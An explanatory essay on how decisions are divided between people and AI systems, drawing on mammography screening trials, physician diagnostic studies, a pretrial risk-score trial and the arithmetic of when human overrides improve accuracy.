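# Human judgment and AI in consequential decisions: who should decide, what overseers need, and what makes the outcome safer

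## What does it mean to divide a decision between a person and an AI system?

Organisations use AI systems to help decide, or to decide outright, which patients need further tests, which defendants await trial in custody, which benefit claims look suspicious and when a car should brake. Automated decision-making is the general name for a process in which a computer system makes or largely determines a decision about a case. In decision support, a narrower category, the system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Most real arrangements fall between a person deciding alone and an unsupervised machine. They differ in what the person and the system each examine, in which order, and which judgment stands when the two disagree.

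Breast cancer screening is a convenient example because researchers have tested several arrangements on the same task. Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 for mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and traditionally two radiologists read each one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a trial of a different routine with about 106,000 women. Software gave each scan a risk score. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Roughly 90 percent of the scans had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 with ordinary double reading, and their reading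 workload fell by 44 percent.

A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back, so the process had a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to act before the decision took effect. The radiologist was also an overseer, the person responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the system's decisions. Dismissing a spot that the software had marked as suspicious was an override, a final decision against the system's output. Overrides can be right or wrong. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes reliance as appropriate when a person who starts out wrong follows correct advice, or a person who starts out right ignores incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The opposite error is automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output when other available evidence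 shows it to be wrong.

But the software in MASAI also decided how many specialists would look at each scan, and no one had to approve that decision.

### The main arrangements

A useful way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens to a case if the person does nothing.

- The AI system advises and a person decides. Without the person, nothing happens. In AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national screening programme, a single radiologist read each scan with the software's help.
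- The AI system decides unless a person objects. Here the human is on the loop: the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene, as with a car that steers itself under the driver's eye. If the person does nothing, the system's decision stands.
- The AI system decides the easy cases and passes on the rest, under a rule known as deferral. MASAI came close to this, but a radiologist still saw every scan. Full deferral would let the software clear the lowest-risk scans with no reader at all.
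- The AI system decides alone. People choose the system beforehand and may audit its results later, but no one looks at a case before the decision takes effect.

A person and an AI system can also judge the same case separately, with a rule for combining their answers. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, the radiologists did not see the software's result. Any scan the software scored above a set risk level went to a consensus conference, even if no radiologist had flagged it.

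These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three studies. The ratio of cancers found with AI to cancers found by standard reading was 1.29 in MASAI. In ScreenTrustCAD it was 1.04 when the software replaced one of two radiologists and 0.98 when the software was the only reader, although people still conferred on the cases it flagged. In AI-STREAM, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review pools the three studies into a ratio of 1.13 (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55) but advises against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions. "AI in mammography" covers several interventions, and a result for one is weak evidence about another.

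The formal arrangement can also differ from what happens in practice. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon has required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which formally puts a human in the loop. The article also cites military targeting, where people may keep the final decision while software cuts the time they have to make it from hours to minutes or seconds. It is doubtful that a person has much control in those seconds. The law has its own tests for what counts as human oversight.

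### Stages of automation

"The AI system advises" is still a coarse description, because a decision has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Earlier scales rated automation on a single range from all human to all machine. With four stages, a designer can automate one heavily and leave the next to a person.

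In an invented benefits office, software collects a claimant's bank and employment records without anyone asking for them, so acquisition is almost fully automatic. A model turns the records into a fraud score, which automates the analysis. A caseworker decides whether to suspend the payment, and if she does, the payment system stops the money automatically. The office can truthfully say that a person makes every decision, but the caseworker sees only the records the software fetched, summarised in a score she did not compute. If the software matched the wrong bank account to the claimant, she may have no way to notice. Her position would be different if she gathered the records herself and the software only suggested a course of action at the end.

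The framework also rests on the observation that automation changes people's work rather than just removing tasks from it. For example, the MASAI radiologists read far fewer scans, and those scans came with a score and marks.

### Errors, base rates and calibration

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. In breast cancer screening, a false positive means the clinic recalls a woman who doesn't have cancer for further tests, and a false negative means the reading misses a cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, lists anxiety and unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures as harms of false positives, and later, less effective treatment as a harm of false negatives. Whoever sets the threshold at which a scan counts as suspicious trades these harms against each other.

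Two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of actual cancers that the reading catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it correctly clears. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common cancer is in the group. The table uses invented numbers for one system, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, used in two places.

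| | Screening: 10,000 women, 100 with cancer | Referral clinic: 10,000 women, 1,000 with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged (true positives) | 80 | 800 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy women flagged (false positives) | 198 | 180 |
| Healthy women cleared (true negatives) | 9,702 | 8,820 |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 29% | 82% |
| Chance of cancer the system states for a flagged woman | 29% | 29% |

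In the screening column, about seven in ten flags are false alarms, although the system is wrong about only 2 percent of healthy women. An overseer who rejects most flags may be doing her job well in screening but would be dangerous in the clinic, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how good an overseer is. Overall accuracy can mislead too. The system is right in 97.8 percent of screening cases, but a rule that cleared every woman would be right in 99 percent.

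The last two rows illustrate calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judge, human or machine, is right. In screening, the system is well calibrated for flagged women: it gives them a 29 percent chance of cancer, and 29 percent of them have it. In the clinic, the same estimate from the same software is far too low because the population is different. Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A system that gave every woman in the screening column a 1 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to recall.

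The real figures look much like the screening column. In MASAI's interim results, 28.3 percent of women recalled with AI support had cancer, against 24.8 percent with double reading. False negatives are harder to count because no one knows at the time which cancers the reading missed. Researchers therefore wait for interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some of these probably grew after the scan, so the count is only a proxy for misses. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity,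 the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was about 80 percent with the software and 74 percent without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the gain in sensitivity as statistically significant, but not the fall in interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

### Judgment, performance and safety

Dividing a decision between a person and an AI system requires balancing three things. The first is human judgment, meaning what a person can tell about a case unaided, including things that never reach the software. The second is how well the AI system performs and how well people oversee it. The third is overall safety, measured by the total harm that the people, system and procedures produce together, including harm from rare, large failures.

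Performance and oversight belong together because the value of an accurate system depends partly on whether someone can tell when it is wrong. But they are different, and people use "AI proficiency" to mean both the machine's competence and a person's skill in working with it. A hospital can improve its software's performance overnight by installing a better version, but its radiologists may then know less about where the software fails than they did the day before. "Accuracy" or "performance" is clearer for the machine, and "overseer proficiency" for the knowledge and skill a person needs to tell when the system is wrong and to act on it.

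Researchers usually score the combination of person and machine by its accuracy on single cases. If the person with AI does better than the person alone, that is augmentation. Complementarity is a stricter standard, under which the two together must beat whichever of them is better alone. Ferrario and colleagues write it in terms of loss, the average error over a set of cases:

L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

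MASAI had no group in which the software read the scans alone, so its result is evidence of augmentation but does not show whether there was complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues warn against reading too much into complementarity even when a team achieves it. Two poor judges can meet the standard by performing slightly better together than either does alone. The average result can also improve while results for one group of patients get worse, and the gain may not justify the extra time and attention.

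Overall safety is even further from what such scores measure. The MASAI team published an interim "clinical safety analysis" of the first 80,033 participants, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises as evidence that cancer detection had not declined. This is sensible to check before continuing a trial, but it covers only a narrow sense of safety. A tired radiologist misreads scans in one clinic, whereas a faulty update could misgrade scans on the same day in every clinic that uses the software. A comparison of average detection rates would most likely never include such a day, so it could show an improvement even if the arrangement had made the worst day worse.

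### Two old starting points

The question of what to hand to a machine is older than modern AI. Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report by ten American psychologists edited by Paul Fitts, considered four possible roles for people in future air traffic control: no role, monitoring an automatic system, performing only certain critical functions, and full control aided by better data displays. To choose among them, the group listed what people and machines each did better. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule) and exercising judgment. Machines appeared better at fast and powerful responses, routine repetition, brief storage of information, deduction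 and computation, and doing many things at once.

Three years later, the psychologist Paul Meehl put one item on that list, judgment, to a harder test. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts who weigh the facts in their heads with formulas that combine the same facts, in predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In the 20 or so comparisons available by 1954, the formula generally did as well or better. In the preface to a later reprint, Meehl counted 136 studies, and the expert did better in no more than 5 percent of them (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

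Some arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose that 30 percent of past parolees with a certain record reoffended. A rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for everyone with that record is wrong 30 percent of the time. If an expert instead predicts "will reoffend" for a share q of them, on hunches unrelated to the outcome, the error rate becomes 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is worse for any q above zero. The expert can do better than the rule only by using predictive information that the record leaves out.

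Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where predictions are scored only on average. These conditions largely reconcile Meehl with Fitts. Meehl's experts made the same kind of prediction repeatedly, whereas Fitts had in mind a controller facing an emergency unlike any he had seen before, with no past cases to average over.

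Reading mammograms now meets all of Recht's conditions. In 1951 the list would have assigned it to humans because it requires perceiving patterns, and no computer could then take in the image. Several of the human strengths on the list were only things that engineers had not yet built machines to do, so a fixed list goes out of date. The 1951 report included the caveat that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) recounts that by 1962 Fitts was calling the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also seen the deeper problem that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers should in principle be able to build a machine that performs it as well.

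de Winter and Dodou nonetheless defend the list. Machines had by then overtaken people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces, but the main regularity, that people automate a function when the machine does it better, still seemed to them to hold. That is fair as a description of what gets automated. It is less help to a hospital or a court, which has to find out which side is better on its own cases and check again when the software changes. Critics in the same literature object that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list in the first place, because automating one part of a job alters the rest of it.

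The Fitts report's view of human attention depends much less on the state of technology. Fitts and his colleagues thought people were poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention when they had little to do, and recommended that machines monitor people. The AI in ScreenTrustCAD did roughly this when it sent a scan to conference after every radiologist reading it had cleared it. A human on the loop instead monitors the machine.

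## Do people and AI systems decide better together than either does alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. The paper reviewed experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI system alone, and the person with the system's help on the same task. All three measurements are needed to tell whether the combination is better than either alone, but many studies, including MASAI, don't measure the system alone. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, each measuring how much the combination gained or lost.

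### A gain over people, a loss against the better party

The experiments used many kinds of scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). People and AI together scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone (95 percent confidence interval for g: −0.39 to −0.07), a small effect by the usual conventions. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 59 percent of the combined scores would fall below the average for the better party alone.

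The combination did better than people alone, with g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Assuming a bell curve again, the average person with AI help would do better than about 74 percent of people without it. The typical result was thus augmentation, meaning an improvement on people alone, without complementarity, which requires beating both people alone and AI alone. An organisation that only compares its staff with and without the software would see the gain but might never learn that the software alone would have done better.

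The figure of 0.64 is probably too high, because statistical tests suggested publication bias in favour of studies in which AI helped people. The tests found no such bias in the comparison with the better party, but that comparison slightly underrates the teams. Its baseline is whichever party scored higher in the experiment itself, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. A manager who has to choose between a person and a system beforehand doesn't have those scores.

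The results also varied very widely around the average. Chance in the sampling of participants explained only about 2 percent of the variation between them, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular arrangement. Much depended on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI system, with g = 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI system alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71), although people with AI help still did much better than people without it.

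Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by one group of researchers, who used the same design, interface and pool of participants for several tasks, with an equally accurate AI system. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI system again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI system, which would account for both results.

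The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). Choosing whether to recall a patient, set bail or stop a benefit payment is a decision task. In creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better (g = 0.19), but the gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant (interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI system's advice and showing them its confidence, made no significant difference.

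In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI system in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. So the main finding is about decision support and is much weaker evidence about other arrangements, such as the one in MASAI. Many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals, and most experiments measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people in the process could still be worthwhile if they prevent rare and very serious errors, even where it lowers average accuracy.

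The AI systems in these experiments are old by now. The search for studies ended three months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and covered only peer-reviewed work, so few if any of the experiments could have used a model that strong. None could have used o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, or anything later. The exact averages may no longer hold. It is harder to dismiss the finding that combining people and AI led to losses on tasks where AI alone did better than people, because there will be more of those tasks as AI systems improve.

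### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger model with professional users. Fifty American physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half had only the normal resources. The cases had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

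Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored their answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, with an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (−4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone three times. Its median score was 92 percent, and it scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

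If the physicians had copied GPT-4's answers, they would presumably have scored far higher. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap. The researchers had refined their prompts over several rounds, while the physicians improvised theirs. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test either explanation. The scoring may also have favoured the model. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, and much of the remaining score rewarded complete lists of findings, which a model produces more readily than a physician under time pressure.

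Goh and colleagues ran a companion trial on management, meaning what to do next for a patient, where there is often no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases, again with or without GPT-4. This time those with the model scored higher. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) later reused the cases and gives median scores of 41 percent for physicians with GPT-4, 34 percent for those without it and 42 percent for GPT-4 alone.

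Physicians gained nearly all of the model's advantage in management but almost none in diagnosis. It isn't obvious why, since both trials used the same model and the same kind of participants. One possible explanation is that GPT-4's lead in management was small, so physicians had less to lose by disagreeing with it. Neither trial showed complementarity, but only the diagnosis trial fits the pattern in which adding a person to a better-performing machine makes the results worse.

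These comparisons also go out of date quickly. On the same five management cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview scored a median of 86 percent, about twice GPT-4's score. That result rests on a single answer to each case, but if it is roughly right, a physician who ignores a correct suggestion now gives up much more than one did in 2023.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The final version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Its best-known part used hospital records instead of prepared cases. The researchers randomly sampled patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They copied text from each record at three points: the first assessment by a nurse, the assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians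 each listed up to five possible diagnoses from that text. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and most of the time they could not guess whether the source was human.

The preprint covers 79 patients and has the fuller breakdown. At the nurse's assessment, o1's list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 65.8 percent of patients, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for the two physicians. By admission, the figures were 79.7 percent for o1 and 75.9 and 68.4 percent for the physicians. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that the published version has 76 patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the published version's headline result as 67 percent for the model and 55 percent for physicians.

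The study had so few patients that 12 percentage points is about nine people. In the preprint, the gap between o1 and the better physician at admission was three people. Still, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, as saying that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. That seems a fair reading, and earlier work with tidy case summaries could not show this. The result is most impressive at the first assessment, when the record contains the least information.

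That is still far from treating patients. Neither the model nor the two physicians saw or spoke to any patients, so the physicians lacked much of what a treating doctor would have. They were also internists rather than emergency specialists (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). The text already contained a lot of other people's judgment. Even the nurse's entry included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes contained the treating doctors' reasoning and plans. An AI system working alone would have to do without these notes or gather the facts itself.

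The sample left out people whom the hospital sent home, who are the most likely to suffer from false alarms. This matters because, Angelo reports, lead author Peter Brodeur says AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do harm. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions are mostly about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, so a good list of diagnoses is only part of the job.

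In another of their experiments, o1-preview earned a perfect score for its written reasoning on 20 teaching cases in 78 of 80 responses, while senior physicians did so in 28 of 80. The researchers then used a measure closer to safety, checking 18 of the cases for diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model named a median of 92 percent of them, not significantly more than the physicians did. Its reasoning scored much higher on average, but the experiment did not show that it was better at avoiding the most dangerous errors, though with so few cases a real difference could have gone undetected.

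The study also did not test physicians working with o1. It provides evidence that a model can outperform physicians on written problems, but that is only one of the comparisons needed to show complementarity.

### Faster but no more accurate

A more recent trial, ALLIANCE, did include all three. It tested Prof. Valmed, a medical language model that has been allowed on the European market as a diagnostic aid since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, which has so far been published as a preprint, without peer review. The researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to work with or without the software on three published cases of uncommon rheumatic or inflammatory disease. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists. According to a trial-registry entry on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language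 models.

The physicians' first choice was right in 33.3 percent of cases with the software and 35.0 percent without it. With three guesses allowed, the figures were 49.2 and 39.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with the software were clearly faster, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others.

Both groups of physicians first answered unaided, and both improved by about the same amount once they consulted their tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent with the software and from 23.3 to 35.0 percent without it. Comparing only the software group's answers before and after would therefore have shown a gain of about 11 percentage points, all of which the physicians could apparently have got from a search engine or a textbook.

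Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3 percent of cases, the same as the physicians using it. This could mean that the physicians mostly accepted its answers, and the researchers reported signs of substantial over-reliance. But equal averages do not prove copying, and with only three cases, the results depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose. The physicians' average confidence with the software was 57 percent, far above their accuracy.

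Halving the time is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, as it seems to have done here. For a busy clinic, it could be the main reason to buy Prof. Valmed. But this trial does not support buying the software to catch missed diagnoses.

### Judges and a risk score

In medicine, the correct diagnosis usually becomes known eventually, but a court's decision can make it impossible to learn whether it was right. If a judge demands cash bail from an arrested person, no one learns how that person would have behaved if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes judges' accuracy hard to measure.

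*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that turns a person's age and criminal history into risk scores for missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula combines the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings and was free to ignore it (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*).

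The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those enrolled. Judges who did not see the recommendation decided against it in about 30 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent for judges who did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but the share of wrong ones stayed about the same. A decision counted as wrong if the judge demanded bail from someone who would have caused no trouble or released someone who did.

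No court let the score decide alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how well it would have done. When the judge and the score agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. When the score recommended bail but the judge released the person, the outcome is on record. When the score recommended release but the judge set bail, the outcome of release is unknown. This happened in 9.4 percent of hearings without the score. The estimate is therefore a range, based on the best and worst possible outcomes in those cases.

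Even with that uncertainty, the score alone looked worse than judges working without it. Following the score would have meant requiring bail in about 37 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judges, and in many of the additional cases bail would have been unnecessary. The score's overall error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher.

How much this matters depends on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, the data favour the judge. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data don't show whether the judge or the score does better, and they did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model. Like the score, it was harsher than the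 judges and made more unnecessary demands for bail.

This seems to contradict Meehl, whose formulas usually did at least as well as experts. Judges may learn something useful at the hearing that the nine facts in the formula leave out. The county's recommendation may also have been too strict. Only about 5 percent of the cases involved a new violent crime, so a rule that requires bail in 37 percent of them must produce mostly false positives on that measure, however well it ranks people by risk. A more lenient threshold might have made the score look better. The trial is good evidence about this county's recommendation but weaker evidence about algorithms in court generally.

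*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even if their advice is good, aids that change decisions so little cannot improve them much.

### The argument for leaving physicians out

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece by former White House health policy adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, investor Vinod Khosla and co-authors. Its opening, posted on the website of Khosla's venture capital firm as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, rejects the prevailing view that AI should support physicians. It singles out the physician Robert Wachter, who predicts that physicians using AI will provide the best care and that care by AI alone will be the cheap version.

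They argue that generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five mental tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They think the gap will probably widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, so a physician who steps in to correct it will tend to make the result worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

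The third step is the boldest, and the medical trials allow a partial check.

| Source and measure | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnosis, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Brodeur and colleagues on the earlier management trial: median score | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| MedPage Today on ALLIANCE: first diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
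| Brodeur and colleagues: diagnosis at first emergency assessment | 54.4% and 48.1% | not tested | 65.8% |

Only the first row clearly shows the pattern described in the *JAMA* article. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so involving them added no accuracy but hardly reduced it. In ALLIANCE the software was no better than physicians with ordinary resources, so the argument's premise that the AI is better fails, and it fails more plainly for the Wisconsin risk score. The strongest support comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found an average loss of 0.54 in cases where AI was better, which is close to the general rule stated in the *JAMA* article. But that average covers very different experiments, almost all of which gave a person the final decision on every case, so it shows that this arrangement often wastes the AI's advantage, not that every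 way of combining the two must do so.

"AI alone" also covers less of the work in these studies than it would in a clinic. People took the histories, examined the patients, wrote the notes and, in the trials by Goh and colleagues, selected and summarised the relevant facts. To replace the physician, an AI system would have to do all of this too, and its errors in gathering information would carry over into its diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

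In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes the related objection that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps in care rather than what happens to people afterwards. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which decision support from a language model improved written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Because the trial tested clinicians using AI, it is not evidence against AI alone in particular. It is an equally good reason to doubt that physicians with AI give better care just because they score better on diagnosis. None of the trials in the table measured patients' health.

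The American Medical Association rejects the idea outright. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. That objection would apply even if AI diagnosed perfectly, so it doesn't answer the claim about accuracy. It works better against the assumption that accurate diagnosis leads to good care, which may also include explaining a frightening result or helping someone choose between treatments.

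Khosla is a technology investor, and investors in medical AI stand to gain if regulators accept its use without a physician. The association represents the profession that would lose the work. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the trials than to the forecasts.

The trials are least informative about how well physicians catch the AI system's mistakes, a task the *JAMA* paper predicts they will do badly. Suppose that a system makes a dangerous error in one case in 100. A set of six test cases then has a 94 percent chance of containing no such error, and even a set of 76 emergency patients would have a 47 percent chance. In a study of six cases, a physician who caught every such error would usually get no credit for it, and might well score lower than the system because of small disagreements on the other cases.

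## When does a human check add accuracy to an AI system's answer?

A physician who checks an AI system's diagnoses will correct some of its errors and reject some of its right answers. Whether the check improves accuracy depends mostly on which happens more often. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into an exact condition for complementarity.

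### Counting overrides

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The person and the AI system each give an answer, and the person then gives a final one. Assume for now that she changes nothing when the two agree. There are four kinds of case:

- Both are right, and so is the final answer.
- Both are wrong. With only two possible answers they have made the same mistake, so the final answer is wrong too.
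- Only the AI system is right. The final answer is right if the person gives way and wrong if she overrides.
- Only the person is right. The final answer is right if she overrides and wrong if she gives way.

The two can therefore differ from the AI system alone only through overrides. Each right override gains a case and each wrong override loses one:

team's right answers − AI's right answers = right overrides − wrong overrides

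The comparison with the person alone works the same way. The team gets one more case right than she would alone each time she rightly defers to the AI system, and one fewer each time she wrongly defers. Complementarity requires the team to be more accurate than both the person and the AI system, so it only has to beat whichever is more accurate. If that is the AI system, her right overrides must outnumber her wrong ones, and if it is the person, the same must be true of her deferrals.

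In this invented example of 1,000 cases, the person rightly overrides the AI 30 times. The last two columns differ only in how often she wrongly overrides it.

| | Cases | AI alone | Person alone | Team, 32 wrong overrides | Team, 16 wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 740 | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 160 | 0 | 128 | 144 |
| Only the person right | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
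| Neither right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | | 900 | 800 | 898 | 914 |

With 32 wrong overrides, the person and the AI system together get 898 cases right, which is far more than she would get right alone but two fewer than the system would without her. If she made half as many wrong overrides, the team would get 914 right, even if she caught no more of the system's errors. Choosing between their two answers can give at most 960 correct cases, because both answers are wrong in the other 40.

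The person who ends at 898 is a reasonably good judge of the AI system. She overrides it in 50 percent of the cases where only she is right and in 20 percent of those where only the system is right, so she is 2.5 times as likely to object when it is wrong. But the system is right in 160 of their 220 disagreements, which gives her 2.67 times as many chances to make a wrong override as a right one, so she makes slightly more wrong overrides than right ones. This is the same base-rate problem as in cancer screening. If the system were right in 180 of 200 disagreements, she would need to be more than nine times as likely to object when it was wrong for her overrides to improve accuracy.

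To improve on the system's accuracy, a reviewer has to know something about the particular case, not just how accurate she and the system are overall. If she knows only that the system is right 90 percent of the time and she is right 80 percent of the time, her best policy is always to follow the system, which gives 900 correct answers in 1,000 cases. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg showing that a rule for combining two judges that uses only their overall accuracy cannot, in general, achieve complementarity, meaning higher accuracy than either judge alone.

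She can also rely on the AI system appropriately most of the time and still not add accuracy. Suppose she overrides the system correctly 31 times and wrongly 32 times. She then accepts most of the right advice that contradicts her (128 of 160 cases) and rejects most of the wrong advice (31 of 60), which satisfies Campagner and colleagues' formal definition of appropriate reliance. Yet the team gets 899 right, one fewer than the system alone.

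### Real and imagined broken legs

Meehl described the kind of fact that justifies overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that nobody would have included them in it, but this one settles the question. In the example above, facts of this kind explain the 60 cases where only the person is right, or at least those cases are where to look for them.

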